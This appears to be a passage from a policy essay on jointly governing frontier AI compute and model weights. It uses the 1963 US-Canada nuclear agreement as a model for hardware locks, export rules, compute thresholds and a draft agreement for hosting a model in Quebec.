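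*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip to enforce rules that governments had agreed on. The rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would lock unless every approving government had signed new ones by then.

That would let any one government shut down everyone's chips, so Aarne and Petrie suggest allowing a majority to extend the old rules. But if there were only three approvers, two could refuse to extend the rules until the third made a concession. If too few signatures were needed, some governments could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the looser ones for their own chips. Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the full veto, because it would give countries behind in AI some leverage over the leaders.

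*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic than Ansari. It rates chips that run only approved jobs as moderately feasible within two to five years. But these chips would need a signature from one verifier rather than from several governments, and the paper warns that the verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it. If the companies started now, that would happen between 2032 and the end of 2034.

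Even much simpler devices are controversial. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. The US semiconductor industry's association called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the bill in November 2026. American inspectors could visit a Genie squadron unannounced, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so an operator could move incriminating equipment beforehand.

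Two governments that wanted joint approval sooner would not need special chips. Sastry and colleagues note that ordinary data-centre software could enforce similar rules. Both governments could keep staff in the control room to check that the software was enforcing them, and Ansari rates on-site inspection as possible today.

### Five decisions in a month

Joint approval is much more practical for training than it was for air defence, because training takes so long. As an illustration, assume a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

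10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. If the parties had to renew their approval every week, they would decide before the start and again after 7, 14, 21 and 28 days. That makes five decisions, the last of them for less than a day's work.

In NORAD's 1963 exercise, two governments had about four minutes to decide. With a week between decisions, officials could read test results, question the developer and find a deputy for a minister who was ill, so the parties would not need an advance authorisation like Pearson's.

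Weekly approval also limits how far a developer could get if it ignored a withdrawal of consent. Assuming the lock worked, the chips would stop within a week. In that time, the chips in the example could do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the run.

Delay would be expensive, though. At an illustrative price of two dollars per chip per hour, leaving all the chips idle would cost 4.8 million dollars a day. A party could do a lot of harm just by signing slowly, without ever formally refusing, so the veto would be a strong bargaining tool.

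Weekly decisions would be too slow for running a finished model, which may answer thousands of questions a second. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) separates the slow decision from its fast enforcement. The people in charge would sign a licence for a particular model, an amount of compute and a period of time, and the chip would enforce those limits without contacting anyone. The licence is a form of advance authorisation, but limited in quantity and time.

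After the 29 days, the parties would have a file of weights that someone could copy. They would need to agree before the first signature where that file would go, perhaps onto protected chips that decrypt it only with both parties' consent. Joint control of the chips used for training gives both parties a say in whether a model is created, but it doesn't by itself give them control of the model afterwards.

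### The American rule on chips abroad

The United States already claims a continuing say over how data centres in other countries use American chips. Until recently, its export controls covered shipping a chip but not renting out its computing power, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import the best chips could therefore rent time on them over the internet from a data centre in a third country.

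On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence for some exports and transfers of advanced chips. Suppliers need one if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. That list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

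Foreign data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. A data centre that bought its chips for another purpose needs a licence if it later starts serving such a company on a large scale. Those that started doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

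Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, summed across linked data centres. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed in the example above, 760 chips would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to customers with far too little computing power to train a frontier model that needs that many operations.

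The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed.

As with the Genie, the United States is placing conditions on equipment in another country. But this time it doesn't own the equipment, and the host government has no vote on the conditions. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter export controls. Malaysia, for example, has to help enforce the American veto without having one of its own. The rule also depends on companies knowing and reporting what their customers do, since nothing in the chips enforces it.

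### If the host state seizes the building

A host government that sent police to seize the chips could probably use them, because today's chips generally run whatever their operator loads. The supplier could respond only by refusing repairs, updates and newer models. The seized chips might remain useful for years.

Licences that expire would make seizure less attractive. In the example, the host could use up the current week's allowance, but the chips would then lock, and it would have to defeat the lock on a very large number of them. Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a finished model may require breaking into only one device, whereas violating the rules on training would require breaking into many. Ansari thinks even a state's best laboratories could not alter thousands of chips one at a time. A software flaw shared by all the chips, or sabotage at the factory, would be much more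 dangerous because either could unlock them all at once.

But a host state may refuse to buy chips that a foreign government can turn off. The same licence that stops a forbidden training run could stop a hospital's computers. Ansari regards this as the main obstacle to remote shutdown, and finds that proposals to divide the shutdown power among several countries exist only in outline. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips could permanently allow certain approved jobs, such as running a model that the parties had judged safe. This would help, because a host that fell out with its supplier would keep its existing services but couldn't train anything new.

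### Undeclared chips

A joint approval covers only the chips that the parties know about. The United States knew how many Genies it had built, and no one else made them. Chip makers also know how many chips they produce, but they lose track of many after the sale. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for just 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times as many as in the example.

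Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. A cheat could fit nearly 10,000 H100s in a site just below that limit and, at the speed assumed above, finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Connecting several such sites could shorten the run. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents, though it is unclear whether this can work at the frontier.

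### A threshold that keeps losing its meaning

A government that requires approval for training runs above 10²⁶ operations is using computation as a stand-in for how capable the model will be. That works only while developers need that much computation to train a dangerous model, and they need less every year.

Measuring the change is difficult because developers tested older and newer models on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them on one scale with the formula

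score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The S-shaped function *σ* keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and then estimated how much less computation newer models needed to reach the same capability. The computation needed fell by a factor of about six each year. The older estimate, a halving every eight months, is equivalent to a factor of just under three each year.

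A single number for capability is a simplification. For instance, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. But even a rough sixfold saving would quickly undermine a fixed threshold. The table applies this saving to the example.

| Time after the first run | Operations for the same capability | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
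|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 290 days |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 48 days |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 hours | 8 days |

After one year, the run would finish before the second weekly decision, so the parties would make one decision instead of five. They would do better to approve an amount of computation than a period of time.

A threshold of 10²⁶ may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The abandoned American rule on weights used the same threshold, so it would not have covered those models either. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute.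 Vladimir Nesov replied in the same forum discussion that the strongest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most", and that the right threshold depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need.

Developers might instead set limits by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company stop at agreed levels of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as with more computation. But Kaplan warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss after pretraining also doesn't measure what models gain in the later stage, when they learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

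Two governments that share one data centre can require both signatures for every job in the building, with standing approval for routine work. They then don't need a threshold, and better algorithms won't exempt a job from the requirement. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that as the necessary computation falls, monitoring known sites still works after finding hidden ones has become impossible. Either government could still leave the arrangement and train a model elsewhere, and it would need fewer chips to do so each year.

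## Which terms of the Canadian agreement could be written into one for a frontier model?

Suppose Canada agrees to host a copy of an American developer's best model in a Quebec data centre, for use by Canadian ministries, hospitals and power companies. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, the United States wants a say in what Canada does with them, and Canada wants to be sure the model will still be running next year. The weights stay encrypted on the site's disks. Only protected chips can decrypt them, and only after all three parties have sent their shares of the key.

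An agreement for this site could borrow from the 1963 notes, the air forces' working practices, and the authorisation that Johnson and Pearson approved in 1965. It could also use a standard text, as the American drafts did. According to White's record, William Lang of the US Defense Department told the Canadian negotiators in November 1962 that the draft for Canada's forces in Europe was the same in substance as American agreements with other NATO allies, except those for ballistic missiles. A standard text would let the hosts of frontier models compare their terms. Technicians would handle the details, which would change with every software update.

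The agreement should cover a series of models. The Genies became operational 22 months after the exchange of notes, and a model that arrived after the same delay would be well behind the newest ones.

| Term | Draft for the Quebec site | Does the Canadian term carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The developer owns the weights; Canada owns its data and the changes it makes through further training | Yes, with an addition |
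| Resident custodians | A small American and Canadian team guards the machines | Yes, but they guard chips and disks |
| Inspection before delivery | Americans inspect the site, and Canadians test the model | Yes, in both directions |
| Joint release | All three parties keep renewing their consent | Needs changing |
| Advance authorisation | The United States and the developer consent beforehand to use in named emergencies | Yes, with tighter conditions |
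| Notice before withdrawal | 90 days, except for a short safety suspension | Needs changing |
| Return or deletion | Canada gives up the chips and disks | Fails for the weights |
| What parliament and the public know | Both legislatures see the main terms before they take effect | Needs changing |

### Ownership, custodians and inspections

Ownership is the easiest term to keep. Canada would promise not to seize the weights or force the developer to license them to anyone else. But Canada would probably want to fine-tune its copy, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as Canadian court records. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Building models that resist modification is an open problem, according to Reuel and colleagues, so the parties would have to agree on who may fine-tune the copy and for what purpose.

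The custodians would guard the machines against tampering and accompany every technician.

Canada would view the American custodians differently than it did in 1962. Ross Campbell, one of the Canadian negotiators, seemed "surprised (but reassured)" to hear that American control continued even when aircraft were on high alert. Strong American custody suited his ministers because they wanted Canada to remain formally non-nuclear. A government hosting a model would worry more that foreign custodians might switch off a service its hospitals need. The draft would therefore let the custodians stop the machines only if they found signs of tampering, and give their American chief a Canadian deputy.

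The inspection requirement could be written into an agreement for a frontier model almost unchanged. The United States inspected Canadian units before delivering warheads. Maloney adds that any Canadian-built aircraft would have needed certification at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico before carrying them. American inspectors could certify a Canadian-built data centre in the same way.

Canada should also test each model before relying on it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, including skilled staff, would cost a country tens of millions of dollars a year.

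### Starting, stopping and ending

An American custodian released a Genie only once, but the parties to this agreement would keep renewing their consent.

Renewals that lasted only a day would make the service unreliable. If each party renewed on 99 days out of 100, independently of the others, all three would renew on only 97 per cent of days (0.99³), and the model would be off for about eleven days a year. The draft would have the parties renew every day but make each renewal last a week, so that one missed day would not stop the model. However, a party that withdrew its consent would have to wait up to a week for the model to stop.

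An agreement for a frontier model needs a separate term that delays withdrawal. Pearson expected that another diplomatic note would be enough to end the 1963 agreement, but to withdraw the rockets, the Americans would have had to land transport aircraft at Canadian bases and collect them. A developer can switch off a model in an evening, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Ninety days' notice would give a hospital time to move to another supplier. The United States or the developer could still suspend the model immediately if either found a dangerous flaw. After seven days they would have to show the evidence to Canada's testers or let Canada run the previous version for the rest of the notice period.

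A promise to return or delete the weights fails because nobody can prove that a host has kept no copy, so the parties have to prevent Canada from ever getting a readable copy. When the agreement ended, the developer and the United States would destroy their shares of the decryption key, and the custodians would count the chips and disks as they left the building. If the Americans suspected cheating, their main sanction would be to withhold newer models.

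### What parliament would know

Pearson concluded the agreement before presenting it to the House of Commons in September 1963, according to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *The Nuclear Question in Canada*. He gave his advance authorisation two years later. A member of parliament who knew only the public terms would have had little idea who would decide in a sudden attack.

Both legislatures would see the agreement for the Quebec site before it took effect, including the conditions and time limits of any advance authorisation. The governments could keep the site's defences secret. Publishing the terms would let hospitals and power companies plan around them, and might also discourage an attacker who hoped to gain time by cutting Ottawa's communications with Washington.

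### A cyberattack on a Saturday night

The site in Quebec holds two models. Ministries use the first every day. The second is much better at finding flaws in software, so the United States restricts it and it stays locked.

One Saturday night, intruders get into a power company's network. Canada's cyber agency can do a lot with the ordinary model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that sorting logs and deciding what to patch first don't require the most capable one. After four hours, the agency concludes that the intruders are using an unreported flaw in a program that hundreds of Canadian companies run.

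The restricted model could help here. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine. Until then only attackers had known about the flaw, and Big Sleep found it early enough to fix it before they could exploit it.

Canada asks Washington to unlock the model, and Washington hesitates for good reasons. A model that can find the flaw can also write an attack on it, American agencies run the same program, and nobody knows whether the intruders are inside Canada's cyber agency too. This example assumes Washington takes 56 hours to agree, the custodians need an hour to check an advance authorisation, and the model needs six hours to find the flaw.

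| Hours after discovery | Without advance authorisation | With advance authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Canada asks Washington for access | Canada declares a named emergency |
| 5 | Washington is still deciding | The custodians confirm the conditions, and the restricted model starts |
| 11 | Washington is still deciding | The model finds the flaw |
| 60 | Washington agrees, and the model starts | Canada is using the model to check its repairs |
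| 66 | The model finds the flaw | The same |
| 77 | Canada is repairing its systems | Access ends unless both governments extend it |

These times are invented, but a published test gives some idea of what a 55-hour difference could mean. British and American testers tried Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to cross. At that pace, an intruder could cross three such networks in 66 hours, but only about half of one in 11. An intruder would move more slowly against defenders, but might move faster with AI.

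With advance authorisation, the model runs unless Washington finds evidence of copying or misuse and acts to stop it, rather than staying locked until Washington decides. The home state would be giving up its chance to refuse in the moment, whereas in 1965 Pearson gave up the host's.

Washington would therefore want narrower conditions than "emergency circumstances". The draft could require all of these:

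- The Canadian government has formally declared a national emergency, as Costa Rica's did in 2022 after a ransomware attack.
- The attack affects infrastructure on an agreed list.
- Only named staff use the model, at terminals inside the guarded building.
- Access lasts 72 hours and has a fixed limit on compute.
- American officials can see every question and answer as it happens.

The custodians would check these conditions without judging whether using the model was wise. The rule about terminals is especially important because this advance authorisation takes effect when Canada's computers are least trustworthy. If the intruders controlled the cyber agency's network, unlocking the model there could give them an excellent hacking tool.

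If the two American shares of the key were kept in Quebec, Canada could try to extract them even when there was no emergency, and if they were kept in Washington, an official could refuse to send them. Two other allies, such as Britain and Australia, could instead each hold a sealed set, and either could send it once the custodians confirmed the emergency. If each ally had a 90 per cent chance of responding in time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one would respond would be 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent. But keeping two sets would also give a thief two places from which to steal the shares.

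A mistake would also do less harm than one with the Genie. If Canada declared an emergency by mistake, its staff would have used a restricted model for up to three days while Americans watched. That could still do harm, but Washington could refuse to renew the authorisation.

### An American-led partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies would help pay and contribute resources such as chip manufacturing, researchers and cheap electricity. Belfield bases the plan on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's financial contribution affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets the aircraft.

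The partnership could run the finished model centrally and give members remote access, which would better protect the weights from theft. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Local copies could respond faster. Inspectors from a proposed international AI agency would watch the licensed bodies for copying and dangerous fine-tuning.

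Belfield compares the second option to a uranium enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can measure how much fuel a reactor has left but have no such check on copies of weights. The draft for Quebec follows the second option but keeps the weights encrypted, so the Canadian operator never handles a readable copy.

The partnership would give allies little formal power. Belfield considers unanimous decisions, one vote for each country, and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each would risk either gridlock or Washington being outvoted. More likely, the United States would decide after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. Pearson got more than that in 1965, because he had a part in the decision itself when there was time to consult him. Belfield is probably right about what Washington would accept, so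 the emergency clause in the Quebec draft would be hard to obtain.

Belfield also assumes that frontier training will keep needing much more compute, and expects a single run to cost 10 to 100 billion dollars within a decade. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would make the partnership "much less motivating", and recent estimates suggest that algorithms have been improving quickly. If that continues, allies may have less reason to pay for a share in a giant training project and more reason to seek secure access to models that companies have already built.

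### Access guarantees and shared data centres

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing guarantees of access to frontier models, like those that protect supplies of energy and defence equipment. The producing state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before doing so, make exceptions for them and provide remedies if it broke these commitments. They also ask developers to build systems that could preserve access for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders during a general shutdown.

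This would help Canada on the Saturday night, but only if the people operating the system followed the rule. The Quebec draft goes further by placing the American shares of the key outside the United States beforehand.

Woodward and Rogoyski also want each country to have a fallback. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing states. They would also keep an open-weight model on machines in their own country and regularly practise switching to it. The two researchers estimate that it would cost a country between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars to build enough capacity to run models for its government and critical services.

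Small countries could share that cost. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples of pooled regional capability include Europe's shared supercomputers and the European Union's plan for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI processors. Another is a supercomputer established in India in 2026 with American chips and money from the United Arab Emirates. Members of these projects could use the shared computing power to run a jointly licensed model.

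Countries that jointly hosted one copy of the model would have fewer sites to guard than if each hosted its own, and they could bargain with the developer as one large customer. But they would have to agree beforehand whose emergency came first if attackers hit several of them at once. The country where the site stood could also cut off the others, so the others would need guarantees from it as well as from the home state.

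### Objections to a joint agreement

Critics could argue that Canada would accept danger without gaining real control. A site holding one of the world's best models would attract spies and perhaps saboteurs. Canada's veto would cover only the machines in Quebec, and the developer could run the model anywhere else. Canada accepted worse terms in the Manhattan Project. Belfield notes that Canada and Britain contributed research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

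Canada's best reason to host the model is to secure its own supply, since it can't get control over the other copies. It should get the notice period and emergency access in writing before it provides land and electricity. The United States may also make unrelated demands. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. If Washington refused both notice and emergency access, Canada would do better to use the model remotely and avoid the risks of hosting it.

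A veto can also block urgent use. According to Time's *Nuclear Impasse*, Pearson raised this objection to Diefenbaker's demand for joint control, asking how he could be sure that the missiles would be armed in time. Advance authorisation solves the problem only for listed emergencies. Adding "any other emergency" would cover the rest but bring back the vagueness of 1965. For an unlisted emergency, the draft could give Washington twelve hours to approve or refuse the request and treat silence as consent.

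A developer can't stop its own government from ordering a shutdown, so a contract with the developer alone wouldn't have protected Canada in June 2026. Customers who reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud companies lost access too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. The developer's home state has to sign the agreement, but its ministers could still use their export powers unless the legislature limited those powers. A law requiring a court to approve any suspension longer than seven days would make the promise much stronger.

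The home state can't fully guarantee what the developer will do. The US government owned the Genies and was not going to go bankrupt, but Woodward and Rogoyski consider today's leading AI developers commercially fragile because they depend on continued investment. The agreement would therefore have to bind any buyer of the developer and, if the company closed, let Canada keep running its current version of the model for a time.

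The hardest objection to answer is that nobody may believe a guarantee in a crisis. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites until 2000, and could still deny the service after that. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "assurances are never fully credible", and expect the problem to be worse for AI because private companies also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

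They reasonably recommend guarantees anyway, along with a fallback. A published promise makes a sudden withdrawal more embarrassing, and other hosts with the same standard agreement would notice. Washington could still order its custodians to switch off the machines in Quebec, so Canada also needs a model it can run without anyone else's key, even if that model is worse at finding the flaw. The US government takes similar precautions. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.
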